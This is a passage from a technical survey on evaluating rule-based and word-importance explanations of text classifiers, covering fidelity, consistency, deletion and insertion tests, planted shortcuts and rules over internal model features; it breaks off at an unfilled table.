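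They also compared the chosen rules with other sets whose F-scores were within 1% of the best. For cryptography, the sets gave 97% of posts the same label, but on average only half the rules were identical. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes the general problem that several incompatible explanations can have the same expected error, in which case the test used to score them cannot identify the right one.

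### Grouping rare words into metafeatures

Word rules often have low recall because each word occurs in few documents. Ramon and colleagues tried to solve this by grouping related features into "metafeatures". They used non-negative matrix factorisation to find features that tend to occur together, and assigned each feature to one group. A metafeature's value is the share of a document's words that belong to its group. A rule can then apply to a document that contains any of several related words.

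One study fitted decision trees with at most 32 rules to the predictions of logistic models and measured fidelity on held-out data. Metafeatures raised fidelity by an average of 6.05 percentage points across nine datasets, but the difference was negligible on the only two text datasets. The table shows these two and Flickr, a dataset about the popularity of photos. Its second column gives the approximate score for always guessing the more common class, calculated from the class shares.

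| Dataset | Commonest class | Fidelity, original features | Fidelity, metafeatures | F-score, original features | F-score, metafeatures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tweets about airlines | 83.9% | 90.5% | 90.8% | 64.0% | 65.5% |
| Newsgroup posts | 95.8% | 96.4% | 96.1% | 32.7% | 27.7% |
| Flickr | 63.1% | 63.2% | 83.7% | 0.8% | 78.1% |

The newsgroup task was to find posts about atheism, which make up about 4% of the total. A fidelity of 96.4% is therefore hardly better than always answering "no" would achieve, and the F-score shows that the rules reproduce few of the classifier's positive predictions. On Flickr, the original features were almost useless for explaining the model, and metafeatures made a large difference.

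Metafeatures also made the explanations of the text classifiers less stable. Ramon and colleagues extracted rules from ten random samples of the training data and measured how much the features in the rules overlapped. With metafeatures, the overlap fell from 33% to 18% for the tweets and from 26% to 16% for the newsgroup posts, partly because the researchers had to form new groups for each sample. Readers must also work out what each group means from its most important words, which Ramon and colleagues assumed, without testing, that people could do.

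### Rules compared with word weights

Cesarini, Malandri and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI for Text Classification*, compared rule-based surrogates with surrogates that give every word a weight. They used 50,000 film reviews, half positive and half negative, and explained a linear support vector machine whose accuracy was 86.3%. They repeated the test with the 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 most common words.

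| Surrogate | Form | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | a weight for each word | 0.99–1.00 |
| Naive Bayes | a weight for each word | 0.86–0.90 |
| Decision tree | 20 rules | 0.76–0.88 |
| BRCG | one or two short rules | 0.55–0.63 |
| Random rules | 100 rules | 0.50–0.53 |

They conclude that explanations based on features have higher fidelity than those based on rules. The experiment favours that result, because the feature-based surrogate, logistic regression, is a linear model like the classifier. The surrogates also differ greatly in size. BRCG's one or two rules had at most 1.5 words on average, while logistic regression with 10,000 words has 10,000 weights. Nobody can read that many weights, so logistic regression may be no easier to understand than the classifier.

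The decision tree's result is still discouraging. With 10,000 words, its fidelity was 0.76, while giving each review's true label would have scored about 0.86. The paper also defines fidelity on the training data, so the scores on new reviews could be lower.

Cesarini and colleagues then showed explanations to 42 people and asked which of four they trusted most. Of the 39 valid answers, 27 were for logistic regression, nine for the decision tree, two for LIME and one for Anchors. Some participants said they chose an explanation because its words related to films or sounded like a review. They were judging plausibility, and the most popular choice happened to be the surrogate with the highest fidelity. However, people tended to classify reviews faster when they saw rules, especially those from Anchors.

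### Consistency and sufficiency

A single fidelity score does not show whether a particular explanation is reliable. Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz (2022), in *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations*, propose two measures for this. Let *e*(*x*) be the explanation for document *x*, such as the rule that decided its class, and let *x*′ be a random document from the same source:

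consistency(*x*) = *P*( *f*(*x*′) = *f*(*x*) given that *e*(*x*′) = *e*(*x*) )

sufficiency(*x*) = *P*( *f*(*x*′) = *f*(*x*) given that *e*(*x*) applies to *x*′ )

Consistency compares documents that receive the same explanation, while sufficiency compares all documents that the explanation fits, including those that receive a different one. Averaging either measure over documents gives a score for the whole system.

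Consistency and sufficiency can differ when several rules match the same document. Suppose a rule list applies {delightful} → positive before {refund} → negative. *Refund* occurs in 50 reviews, of which the classifier labels 45 negative. The only ones that also contain *delightful* are four of the other five. The first rule decides these four, so the second decides 46. For a negative review that the second rule explains, consistency is calculated over the 46 reviews that the rule decides, giving 45/46, or 0.98. Sufficiency is calculated over all 50 that contain *refund*, giving 45/50, or 0.90. A reader who sees the second rule without the list needs the lower figure. In a surrogate decision tree, every document follows exactly one path, so the two measures are equal.

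Consistency is stricter than fidelity. In the example with a fidelity of 87%, treat "a rule matches" and "no rule matches" as the two explanations. The consistency of the whole system is then

0.3 · (0.95² + 0.05²) + 0.7 · (0.836² + 0.164²) = 0.78

This is the accuracy of someone who sees only the explanation and guesses each class as often as it occurs with that explanation. The surrogate is more accurate because it always chooses the more common class. Dasgupta and colleagues prove that guessing in proportion produces at least as many errors as choosing the most common class, and at most twice as many. Here the error rate is 22% for guessing in proportion and 13% for choosing the more common class.

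They tested four ways of highlighting words on a linear classifier of film reviews, using samples of 1,000 reviews.

| Highlighted words | Consistency | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| The word with the largest weight | 0.69 | 0.71 |
| The anchor | 0.54 | 0.61 |
| The first word | 0.37 | 0.48 |
| All words | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Highlighting every word scores zero, although it should score 1.00 because identical texts always get the same prediction. Every review in the sample was different, and the estimate counts an explanation as a failure if there is no other document to compare it with. Counting such explanations as failures also lowers the other scores. Dasgupta and colleagues prove that when every explanation is unique, no finite sample can distinguish a perfect explainer from one that scores 0.5.

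Short rule lists are much easier to check because the same rules recur. For 1,000 documents and 20 rules that each explain 5% of them, the typical error of the consistency estimate is at most about 0.06 by the paper's bound. For 5,000 equally common explanations, the bound is 0.82, which is too loose to be useful for a measure between 0 and 1.

These metrics only compare outputs, although the paper calls them measures of faithfulness. Suppose every review contains both *the* and *a*, and an explainer highlights *the* whenever the classifier's output is "positive" and *a* whenever it is "negative". The explainer's consistency is perfect even if the classifier ignores both words. Sufficiency detects this problem because both words occur in every review, but it would not detect an explainer that highlights a word that merely occurs alongside the one the classifier uses.

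### Whether a surrogate with known errors is useful

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) argues against using surrogates to justify decisions that seriously affect people's lives. If a surrogate matched the original model perfectly, nobody would need the original, so a surrogate that explains a black box must be wrong somewhere. If the surrogate agrees with the model 90% of the time, a tenth of the explanations are wrong. Rudin argues that people who cannot know whether an explanation is correct cannot trust it or the model it explains.

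She proposes using models that people can understand directly instead. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) summarises her position as requiring that nobody use a black box for such decisions without proving that no interpretable model is similarly accurate. Her main example is COMPAS, a commercial system that US courts use to predict whether a person will be arrested again. She reports that three simple rules about age and past crimes are just as accurate. But she makes this argument mainly for structured data with meaningful features. For text, Ramon and colleagues cite several studies in which models with fewer features made worse predictions, so replacing the black box may reduce accuracy.

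Sullivan (2024) replies in *SIDEs* that science has not traditionally required strict fidelity to the truth. Scientists often distort a theory or model on purpose, and the task is to distinguish these idealisations from deceptive explanations. *Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations* (2026) also accepts that approximate explanations can show how a model's inputs relate to its outputs, if analysts check the explanations' fidelity.

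The reply is convincing for some uses. An auditor who wants to know whether a classifier treats complaints about refunds unfairly can use a rule to find reviews worth reading. If the rule is wrong for 15 of 300 reviews, the auditor wastes a little time. The error matters more to a person who receives one of those 15 explanations as the reason for a decision. Anyone who can query the classifier can detect these cases by comparing its output with the rule's, and can withhold the explanation when they differ. Rudin's 10% of wrong explanations can therefore be detected, at least where the rule and the classifier give different outputs.

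An audit needs more than an average error rate because the errors may be concentrated in one group. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 reviews are by people writing in a second language. The classifier labels 90 of them negative, but no rule matches any of them. Fidelity is still 87% overall but only 10% for this group, and an auditor who relied on the rules would miss that the classifier labels most of the group's reviews negative.

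Part of the disagreement is about the word "explanation". Rudin accepts that many of these methods produce useful statistics about a model's predictions, but suggests calling the results "summaries of predictions" or "trends" instead. Those terms fit a rule list with a published error rate well.

Rudin's other objection is harder to answer because it applies even when the outputs agree. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to the outputs of COMPAS. That model depended on race, and ProPublica concluded that COMPAS did too. Rudin considers it entirely possible that COMPAS uses age and criminal history, which are correlated with race in the data, but not race itself. Higher fidelity would not have settled whether COMPAS uses race, since a model that uses race and one that uses only features correlated with it can produce nearly the same outputs.

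## Testing whether the classifier relies on the words in a rule

Suppose a classifier labels a review negative exactly when it contains the word *terrible*. *Terrible* occurs in 400 of 1,000 reviews. *Refund* occurs in 50, and 45 of these also contain *terrible*, since people who want their money back are often angry. The rule {refund} → negative therefore has a confidence of 0.90, with the same lift, NPMI and chi-square statistic as in the earlier example. It will also hold for about 90% of new reviews from the same source that contain *refund*. Yet adding *refund* to a review or deleting it never changes the prediction.

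Dividing the reviews by both words exposes the problem:

| | Contains *terrible* | Does not contain *terrible* |
|---|---|---|
| Contains *refund* | 45 reviews, all called negative | 5 reviews, all called positive |
| Does not contain *refund* | 355 reviews, all called negative | 595 reviews, all called positive |

*Refund* makes no difference in either column. But an analyst has to suspect *terrible* before drawing up this table, and only five reviews contain *refund* without *terrible*. If all 50 had contained *terrible*, the counts could not have separated the effects of the two words. Analysts therefore alter the texts and run the classifier again.

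### Necessary and sufficient words

An altered text can show whether a word is necessary for a prediction or sufficient for it. Balkır, Nejadgholi and colleagues (2022), in *Necessity and Sufficiency for Explaining Text Classifiers*, define both as probabilities over texts similar to the one being explained. For a word *w* and a class *c*, they are

necessity = *P*( the class changes when other words replace *w*, given that the text contains *w* and receives *c* )

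sufficiency = *P*( the class becomes *c* when *w* is put in, given that the text lacks *w* and receives another class )

In the example above, necessity and sufficiency are both 1 for *terrible* and 0 for *refund*, but with real classifiers they often differ. For example, a perfect hate speech detector would need the word *women* to flag "I hate women", because "I hate oranges" is not hate speech. But the word should be far from sufficient, since most sentences that mention women are harmless.

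Balkır and colleagues report that the sufficiency and necessity scores are associated with different errors. If the name of a group is sufficient for a "hateful" label, the classifier is likely to flag harmless sentences about that group. If the name is not necessary, the classifier is likely to flag sentences such as "I really can't stand cauliflower", because it ignores who or what the speaker dislikes. A rule that links a word to a class does not show which of these problems the classifier has.

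### DISCO inserts phrases into neutral texts

DISCO, the method that Zhang and colleagues published in 2024, combines rule mining with a test of sufficiency:

1. Search the classifier's training texts for phrases that reach a minimum support, which ranged from 20 texts for long film reviews to 200 for two other datasets.
2. Run the classifier on these texts and keep the phrases that have a high NPMI with one of the predicted classes.
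3. Collect neutral contexts, which are pieces of training text for which the classifier gives both classes almost the same probability.
4. Insert each phrase into these contexts and run the classifier again. Keep the phrase as a rule if the average prediction for its class exceeds 0.7.

Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with a classifier trained only on positive book reviews and negative film reviews. The phrase "this book" is associated with the positive class, so it passes the NPMI filter. If the classifier still mostly predicts "positive" when the phrase appears in a context such as "is on the table", the phrase itself influences the prediction. *Refund* would fail this test, because adding it to a neutral text would leave the probabilities almost equal.

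The next table shows how many phrases remained after each step for BERT, a 2018 language model that researchers often adapt for classification. Movies contains long film reviews, and SST-2 contains single sentences from reviews. In MultiRC, the classifier decides whether an answer to a question is correct according to a passage. In CLIMATE-FEVER, it decides whether a passage is relevant to a claim about the climate.

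| Dataset | Frequent phrases | After the NPMI filter | After insertion | Share of candidates kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Movies | 350 | 228 | 154 | 68% |
| MultiRC | 547 | 130 | 127 | 98% |
| SST-2 | 125 | 67 | 17 | 25% |
| CLIMATE-FEVER | 272 | 79 | 77 | 97% |

The insertion test rejected three quarters of the candidates for SST-2 but only five of the 209 for MultiRC and CLIMATE-FEVER. The classifier may respond to nearly every phrase in those two datasets, or the test may be too easy to pass.

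Neutral texts are the easiest to influence. If the test averages probabilities, a phrase can pass by raising the average from 0.5 to just above 0.7. In a logistic model, a phrase that raises the probability of the negative class from 0.50 to 0.70 in a neutral text would raise it only from 0.05 to 0.11 in a clearly positive review. Zhang and colleagues describe a rule as a case in which the model relies mainly on the phrase instead of understanding the whole input, but passing the test shows only that the phrase can change the prediction when the classifier is otherwise near 0.5.

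The altered texts are also often ungrammatical. To test *'t seem to*, DISCO produced "the cinematography and general beauty of this part 't seem to breathtaking". A classifier may tend to choose one class for garbled input. The paper prints three MultiRC rules, one for each of three classifiers, and all three predict "false". A classifier that properly checks answers against passages might also choose "false" after DISCO has inserted unrelated words into both. Inserting random phrases of the same length would show how often this happens.

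Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they take contexts only from the training data, that choosing neutral ones narrows the selection further, and that the resulting texts may differ from those the classifier normally receives.

### DISCO's results with planted phrases, human raters and LIME

Zhang and colleagues planted shortcuts in training data to test whether DISCO finds the shortcuts a classifier has learned. They added phrases to the start of training texts, such as "this review is crawled" for positive reviews and "ten nine eight seven" for false answers in MultiRC. Either 20% or 80% of the texts received a phrase, and either 60% or 90% of these texts had the label paired with the phrase. They left the test texts unchanged.

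With the higher value of both settings, DISCO found the planted phrases on every dataset except SST-2. Strengthening the link between phrase and label helped more than altering more texts. The paper is inconsistent about how the phrases affected the classifiers. According to the abstract, the shortcuts reduced performance by 18.8%, but according to the results section, the planted phrases had minimal effect on test performance.

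DISCO's failures are hard to interpret because a classifier may not learn a planted phrase, particularly one that appears with the right label only 60% of the time. Its successes are also weak evidence that the insertion step works. Each planted phrase is frequent and associated with a label, so the first two steps might have found it without insertion. A stricter experiment would include a phrase like *refund*, which accompanies the predicted class but does not affect the prediction, and check that DISCO rejects it.

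Four machine-learning developers then judged rules from classifiers trained on the original data. They marked a rule as a "wrong reason" if it was incomprehensible or implausible, such as "in its" → positive. Zhang and colleagues measured the raters' agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 for complete agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. The raters agreed completely on MultiRC, and kappa was at least 0.54 for two of the three classifiers on CLIMATE-FEVER. For one SST-2 classifier it was −0.041, partly because some rules were as short as *n't* → negative. These judgements concern plausibility. A classifier may respond to *n't* for a good reason, since negation often makes a review negative.

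Zhang and colleagues also compared the rules with LIME's word scores for individual predictions. They took the 15 phrases that applied to the most texts, before and after the insertion test, and measured how highly LIME ranked their words.

| Dataset | Agreement with LIME before insertion | Agreement with LIME after insertion |
|---|---|---|
| Movies | 0.923 | 0.913 |
| SST-2 | 0.836 | 0.839 |
| MultiRC | 0.885 | 0.902 |

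Filtering the candidate phrases by insertion hardly changed agreement, even on SST-2, where it removed 50 of the 67 candidates. Agreement should have risen clearly if insertion separates phrases that influence the classifier from those that merely accompany its predictions. Either the removed phrases were no worse than the others, or the agreement score does not reflect the difference.

The score is lenient. In the paper's example, a three-word text has LIME scores of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.4, and the rule consists of the first two words. Agreement is 0.89, even though the rule's first word is the least important in the text. A rule for the phrase "terrible refund" could score 1.00 if LIME gave all the weight to *terrible*. High agreement is therefore not evidence that the classifier relies on every word in a rule.

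A second comparison used ExPred, which learns from human annotations to select the words that support a prediction. Agreement on SST-2 rose more clearly with ExPred, from 0.779 to 0.824. But because ExPred imitates human choices, the rise may mean that the remaining rules were more plausible.

### Deleting the words

Deletion is a more common test than insertion. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark for explanations of text classifiers, proposed two scores. If *m*(*x*) is the probability that the classifier gives its predicted class for the text *x*, and *r* is the set of highlighted words, then

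comprehensiveness = *m*(*x*) − *m*(*x* without *r*)

sufficiency = *m*(*x*) − *m*(*r* alone)

If removing *terrible* from a review lowers the classifier's probability for "negative" from 0.95 to 0.10, the word's comprehensiveness score is 0.85. If the classifier also gives 0.95 to the word alone, its sufficiency score is 0. High comprehensiveness scores and low sufficiency scores are good. The names are easy to mix up. *Explanation Bias is a Product* (2025) describes sufficiency in its text as the effect of removing the highlighted tokens, although its formula keeps only those tokens.

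*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) counts how often deleting tokens changes the predicted class, which works even for the many black boxes that return only a class. It deletes the same number of tokens for each explanation method and compares the results with random deletion. The same test works for a rule. For {refund} → negative, deleting *refund* from the 45 reviews that fit the rule changes no predictions. If each review has 20 words, and only deleting its single *terrible* changes the prediction, deleting a random word would change 5% of predictions on average. The rule therefore does worse than random deletion on this test, despite its confidence of 0.90.

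The random baseline is needed because deleting even random words can lower the probability of the predicted class. The next table shows average comprehensiveness in ERASER's tests, which removed between 1% and 50% of the tokens in order of importance. FEVER is the fact-checking dataset described earlier, and e-SNLI consists of short sentence pairs for natural language inference.

| Words removed | Movies | FEVER | e-SNLI |
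|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen by LIME | 0.187 | 0.212 | 0.437 |
| Chosen by attention weights | 0.129 | 0.037 | 0.105 |
| Chosen at random | 0.058 | 0.034 | 0.081 |

Words chosen by attention weights scored 0.105 on e-SNLI, compared with 0.081 for random words, which is weak evidence that the classifier relies on the chosen words. On FEVER, the two scores were almost equal. LIME's words scored clearly higher than random ones on all three datasets.

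DeYoung and colleagues called the measurement of faithfulness an open question and did not claim that their scores were the best. Researchers still use them, now on much larger models. *Don't Go Breaking My LLM* (2026) applied both scores to large language models, but used only 200 examples per dataset because the scores take a lot of computation.

#### When deletion gives the wrong answer

Deleting a word does not reveal its influence if another word in the text has the same effect. Suppose a classifier labels a review negative if it contains *terrible* or *awful*. In a review with both, deleting either one changes nothing, so both appear irrelevant. Adding either word to a positive review would show its influence. Insertion, however, misses words that matter only in combination with others, such as *women* in "I hate women". An analyst therefore needs to try both tests, and to delete related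 words together, before rejecting a rule.

A poor sufficiency score can also come from the task itself. Weinbauer, Stadler and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Sufficient Explanations*, call an explanation sufficient if every text that contains it gets the same class. If "great" is a complete positive review and "not great" a negative one, no part of the first review is sufficient, because the second contains all of it. They prove that sufficient explanations exist for every text if and only if no text is contained in another with a different class. Nine of the ten datasets they examined, which covered molecules, proteins, peptides and sentiment, violated this condition.

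The result applies to rules that test only for the presence of words. If a document is instead a list of which vocabulary words are present and which are absent, no document contains another, and sufficient explanations always exist. A rule such as "*great* and no *not*" uses the information about absent words. Including absent words makes the conditions longer, as in the newsgroup rules that Sushil and colleagues extracted.

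Which explanation does better can also depend on the test. Hase, Xie and Bansal compared LIME and Anchors in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (2021). On SNLI, the inference dataset discussed earlier, LIME had much better comprehensiveness (82 against 56, in percentage points of probability), but Anchors had better sufficiency (12 against 20, where lower is better). LIME did better on both measures on the other four datasets.

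Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove that such reversals can occur between comprehensiveness, sufficiency and infidelity, a third score that compares the changes an explanation's weights predict with the classifier's actual changes. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) also lists several non-equivalent ways to measure faithfulness. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that evaluators have to justify their choice of test by the explanation's purpose. For example, a customer who asks which word to remove from a flagged message needs to know which word is necessary for the flag, while an auditor who worries that a group's name triggers a label by itself needs to know whether the name is sufficient.

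### Planting a shortcut and checking that the classifier learned it

Deletion and insertion scores are difficult to check because nobody knows which words a neural network really uses. Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, solved this by creating classifiers for which they did know. Their procedure resembles DISCO's planted phrases but adds a check that the classifier learned the shortcut:

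1. Choose special tokens that do not occur in the dataset and a rule by which they determine the label.
2. Copy some of the training texts, insert the tokens at random positions, and set the labels by the rule. The new dataset is 20% larger than the original.
3. Train one classifier on the new dataset and another on the original.
4. Test both on texts whose labels depend entirely on the special tokens. The classifier trained with the shortcut should be almost always right, and the other should do no better than chance.
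5. Ask each explanation method for the most important tokens, and measure what share of them are the planted ones.

In the fourth step, the classifiers trained with shortcuts were right at least 99.7% of the time, while those trained without them were right 50% of the time. Only the planted tokens predict the label in these texts, so the classifiers trained with shortcuts must have relied on them.

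Bastings and colleagues used three kinds of shortcut. In the simplest, one token determines the label. In the second, that token determines the label only if another token is also present. In the third, the order of two tokens determines the label. Shortcuts that combine tokens also occur in real data. Other researchers had found that when a film review contained a rating such as "3 out of 10", classifiers trained on such reviews largely ignored the rest of the text, though neither number in the rating means much alone.

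The table shows the results for LIME with 3,000 variants per text on BERT classifiers. The Toxicity dataset contains comments from Wikipedia.

| Shortcut | SST-2 | IMDB | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single token | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Token with a second token present | 0.88 | 0.77 | 0.59 |
| Ordered pair | 0.77 | 0.71 | 0.78 |

LIME nearly always found a single token but often missed part of a pair. Ranking tokens by the size of the gradient scored at least 0.99 on seven of the nine BERT tests, but only about 0.5 on six of the nine LSTM tests. A method that does well on one classifier or one kind of shortcut may therefore fail on another.

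The procedure tests explanation methods, so it cannot confirm a particular rule about a classifier already in use. A planted token is also unusually easy to find because it never occurs in the original texts and its rule has no exceptions. Bastings and colleagues tested only two-class tasks in English and two types of neural network, with one training run for each.

Planting two words would test a rule-mining method better than planting one, because counting alone would give a single planted word a confidence of 1. One word would determine the label, and the other would appear with it in 90% of cases. The experimenter would then have to check that the classifier ignored the second word, using texts that contain only one of the two. A good method should return the first word and reject the second.

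### Texts unlike the training data

Deleting and inserting words produce texts that people would not write. Critics object that a prediction may then change because the text is strange rather than because it has lost relevant information. Schoenegger and colleagues' detectors, discussed below, are an extreme case because missing words may be a clue to who wrote a text.

Hase and colleagues reply that for a fixed classifier the cause is unambiguous, because the analyst changed certain words and the output changed. Asking what would have happened if such texts had been normal amounts to asking about a classifier with different training data.

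They think a different form of the objection is stronger. People expect an explanation to reflect what the classifier learned from its data. But the classifier has learned nothing about texts with missing words, so its output for them depends partly on accidents such as the random numbers used at the start of training. They imagine a BERT classifier trained on single-word texts. Replacing the word with BERT's mask token, a placeholder, always produces the same input, which never occurred in training, so every importance score depends on an output that the classifier could not have learned.

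Even so, the rule {refund} → negative in the opening example still fails the test, because the classifier there ignores *refund* in every text. The problem matters when a prediction does change. The change proves that the classifier can respond to the word, but its response to a broken sentence may not reflect how it treats ordinary reviews.

#### Gentler ways to remove a word

One remedy is to remove words in the way that disturbs the classifier least. Hase and colleagues compared five ways of removing tokens by taking out 20%, 50% or 80% of them at random and measuring how much accuracy fell. It fell least when they replaced the tokens with the mask token or blocked attention to them. Replacing the tokens' vectors with zeros was up to 10 percentage points worse, and deleting the tokens from the text was up to about 5 points worse. Someone with access only to a classifier's outputs cannot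 block attention or alter vectors, and may not know which mask token the classifier recognises, so deletion is often the only option. They also cannot use the method in *Noiser* (2025), which masks parts of each token's vector in proportion to the token's importance.

Another remedy is to include incomplete texts in the training data. Hase and colleagues trained classifiers on every text twice, once in full and once with most tokens removed. Accuracy on ordinary texts fell by only 0.7 points on average, while accuracy on incomplete texts rose by up to 22.9 points. The explanation scores also changed considerably. On a dataset of yes/no questions, for example, LIME's comprehensiveness fell from 52 to 36, so much of the original score may have come from the incomplete texts being unlike the training data. This training has to happen before the classifier goes into use, because an auditor who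 retrains it later is testing a different classifier from the one that customers face.

#### Fluent replacements

Balkır and colleagues replace words with fluent alternatives from a language model. Earlier work had used BERT for this, but BERT predicts the original word about half the time. If it puts *terrible* back, for example, the classifier's prediction stays the same and the word appears unimportant.

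They instead used a model that can fill a gap with one to seven tokens, and trained it only on texts labelled neutral. A model trained on all reviews might fill a gap next to *refund* with *terrible*, because the two words often occur together. The classifier would then predict "negative", and the test would reproduce the correlation it was supposed to remove. Training on one class reduces this risk, but it requires labelled texts and a class that can serve as neutral. A sentiment classifier with only positive and negative classes has no obvious neutral class.

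Fluent replacements also did badly in Hase and colleagues' comparison, where averaging predictions over likely replacements often reduced accuracy by 10 points more than the best method did. However, they treated a fall in accuracy as a sign that the texts were unnatural, and a fluent replacement can also lower accuracy by turning a positive review into a negative one that reads naturally.

#### Cheating on the test

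The owner of a classifier can also exploit strange inputs to make it look well explained. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) describes how to raise ERASER's scores by detecting the altered texts and changing the output only for those. On medical articles, this raised the comprehensiveness of randomly chosen words from 0.05 to 0.65, while the model's F-score on ordinary texts stayed at 58.2. An auditor can make this harder by using fluent replacements, or by looking for real texts that contain one word without the other. In the opening example, only five reviews contain *refund* but not *terrible*, but no detector could distinguish them from ordinary reviews.

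### Anchors and detectors of machine-generated text

The difficulties all arise in *An Evaluation of Explanation Methods for Black-Box Detectors of Machine-Generated Text* (Schoenegger, Xia and Roth, 2024). The study used LIME, Anchors and SHAP to explain three programs that decide whether a person or a language model wrote a document. SHAP divides the credit for a prediction among the words. The 305 documents were answers to questions, written by people or by ChatGPT.

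In one test, a pointing game, the researchers built hybrid documents from randomly chosen sentences, some written by people and some by ChatGPT. If a detector classified a hybrid as machine-written, an explanation method scored a hit when its most important word came from a ChatGPT sentence. An anchor does not rank its words, so its score was the share of its words that came from sentences of the predicted class. This test avoids deletion, but it assumes that a detector bases its decision on sentences of the class it predicts. A detector could classify a document as machine-written because of something odd in a human sentence.

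The other test removed the words that each method selected. If an explanation is faithful, removing its words should quickly lower accuracy on documents that the detectors had classified correctly.

| Method | Pointing game | Fall in accuracy after removing ten words |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.565 | 51.2 points |
| LIME | 0.546 | 46.9 points |
| Anchors | 0.589 | 28.3 points |
| SHAP | 0.692 | 50.4 points |

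Anchors did slightly but significantly better than chance in the pointing game, and much worse than chance in the removal test. Schoenegger and colleagues point out that an anchor contains enough words to keep a prediction the same, but these need not be the words whose removal changes the prediction most. An anchor may also have fewer than ten words, so the number of words removed may differ between methods. On the 105 predictions that were initially wrong, however, anchors did better than chance in the removal test. Removing the anchors' words changed all of these predictions, while removing random words changed 75%.

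No method beat random removal on the correct predictions, which suggests that the detectors were reacting to damage to the text rather than to the loss of particular words. Elsewhere in the study, Schoenegger and colleagues noticed that replacing words at random made texts look more human to the detectors. If removal has the same effect, many machine-written documents would change class whichever words were removed.

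The anchors were also less reliable than usual. The standard software often failed to finish a document within an hour, so the researchers lowered the required precision from the default of 0.95 to 0.75 and changed at most 20% of the tokens in each variant. If a detector seldom changes its decision after such small edits, almost any word can qualify as an anchor. The anchors from five runs on the same document agreed poorly, scoring 0.16 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

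Finally, 36 people with a background in computer science predicted the detectors' decisions before and after seeing explanations. Their accuracy barely changed with Anchors, going from 69.4% to 69.9%. They rated LIME's explanations the most useful of the three, but their accuracy fell from 74.1% to 64.4% after seeing them.

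## Where word rules fall short, and rules over internal features

A surface rule can test for a word that the classifier relies on and still apply to very few documents. Adding more rules can fix only part of this problem, because rules about which words occur in a text cannot separate texts that contain the same words.

### What rules about words cannot express

A surrogate gives the same output to any two documents that meet the same conditions, so its fidelity cannot exceed

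Σ max over *c* of *p*(*s*, *c*), for all patterns *s*

Here *s* is a pattern of met and unmet conditions, and *p*(*s*, *c*) is the share of all documents that have that pattern and that the classifier assigns to class *c*. Suppose the only condition is that the review contains *refund*. In the running example, the classifier predicts negative for 45 of the 50 reviews that contain *refund* and positive for 595 of the other 950. A surrogate with only this condition can match at most 640 of the 1,000 predictions, while always answering "positive" would match 600.

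Adding more words to the rules raises the limit, but only slowly, because people can express the same request in many ways. "I want my money back" and "please reverse the charge" both ask for a refund without using the word "refund". A classifier built on a language model may treat them alike, but a surrogate needs a separate rule for each wording, and each rule has less support than a single rule covering all the wordings would.

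Itemset rules ignore word order, so no set of them can distinguish "The critics loved it but I hated it" from "The critics hated it but I loved it", which contain the same tokens. Rules that match ordered phrases, such as "not good", can tell such sentences apart.

Sometimes the evidence for a label is also split between distant sentences. A review may open with "My brother gave me these reasons to see the film", continue with ten sentences of praise, and end with "He was wrong about all of them". A rule would have to connect the first and last sentences and ignore the praise in between. Other reviews have no word that indicates the correct label. "I have had more fun at the dentist" is a complaint, but its only evaluative word is *fun*. An itemset could identify this review but would match hardly any others.

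Rules about words lose less information when they describe a linear classifier that uses only word counts, because the classifier also ignores word order. They should lose more when they describe a language model, which processes all the words in context.

### How J-Miner turns hidden states into conditions

*J-Miner* measures this loss by fitting the same kind of linear rule twice, once to literal words and once to signals inside the classifier. Its main classifiers are copies of Qwen3.5-0.8B, a language model with 0.8 billion parameters, each trained further for one task. The six two-class tasks are spam in text messages, sentiment in tweets, formality, film reviews from IMDB, toxic comments and sarcastic headlines. The method works as follows:

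1. Run the classifier on a text and record its hidden states, the lists of numbers that represent each token after each layer. J-Miner uses the last ten layers.
2. Translate each hidden state into words with a "Jacobian lens". The lens multiplies the state by a matrix that estimates how a small change at that layer would affect the final layer, averaged over 1,000 unrelated passages. The model's own output step then gives every vocabulary word a score.
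3. Keep the three highest-scoring words for each token and layer. Remove fragments and words that name the task or its classes, such as *toxic*, and combine the rest into one set for the text. The set may include *worse* even if the text does not.
4. Drop words that appear in fewer than 3% of these sets, and rank the others by the gap in frequency between the predicted classes.
5. Keep the top words, usually 16, and fit a rule to the classifier's predictions.

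For a word *v* and two classes, the gap is

gap(*v*) = | *p*(*v* | class 1) − *p*(*v* | class 0) |

Balanced fidelity is the average of the agreement rates for the two predicted classes. The paper proves that the best rule using *v* alone has a balanced fidelity of ½ + gap(*v*)/2. For the literal word *refund*, the gap is 45/400 − 5/600 = 0.104, so the best balanced fidelity is 0.55. Like NPMI, the gap is larger for words that account for much of a class, so the rare word *abysmal* has a gap of only 0.005.

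The linear rule computes a score

*z* = *b* + *w*₁*c*₁ + … + *w*₁₆*c*₁₆

where *c*ⱼ is 1 if the *j*th word is in the text's set and 0 otherwise. It predicts class 1 if the score is above zero. The Boolean alternative joins up to five conditions with AND, OR and NOT. For the comparison with literal words, the paper keeps the support threshold, the ranking and the linear fit, but replaces each text's set with the words that actually occur in the text.

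### How much fidelity the literal words lose

On the five two-class tasks with at least 32 eligible words, rules that use a single literal word reach a fidelity of 61.4%, and rules that use 32 words reach 74.6%. Rules that use one internal variable reach 80.4%, and rules that use 16 reach 91.6%. All these figures come from texts that *J-Miner* did not use to choose the variables or fit the rules. The next table adds the sixth task and three with more than two classes. HateXplain contains hateful and offensive posts, and the SNIPS sets contain commands for a voice assistant.

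| Task | Commonest class | 16 literal words | 16 internal variables | Boolean rule over internal variables |
|---|---|---|---|---|
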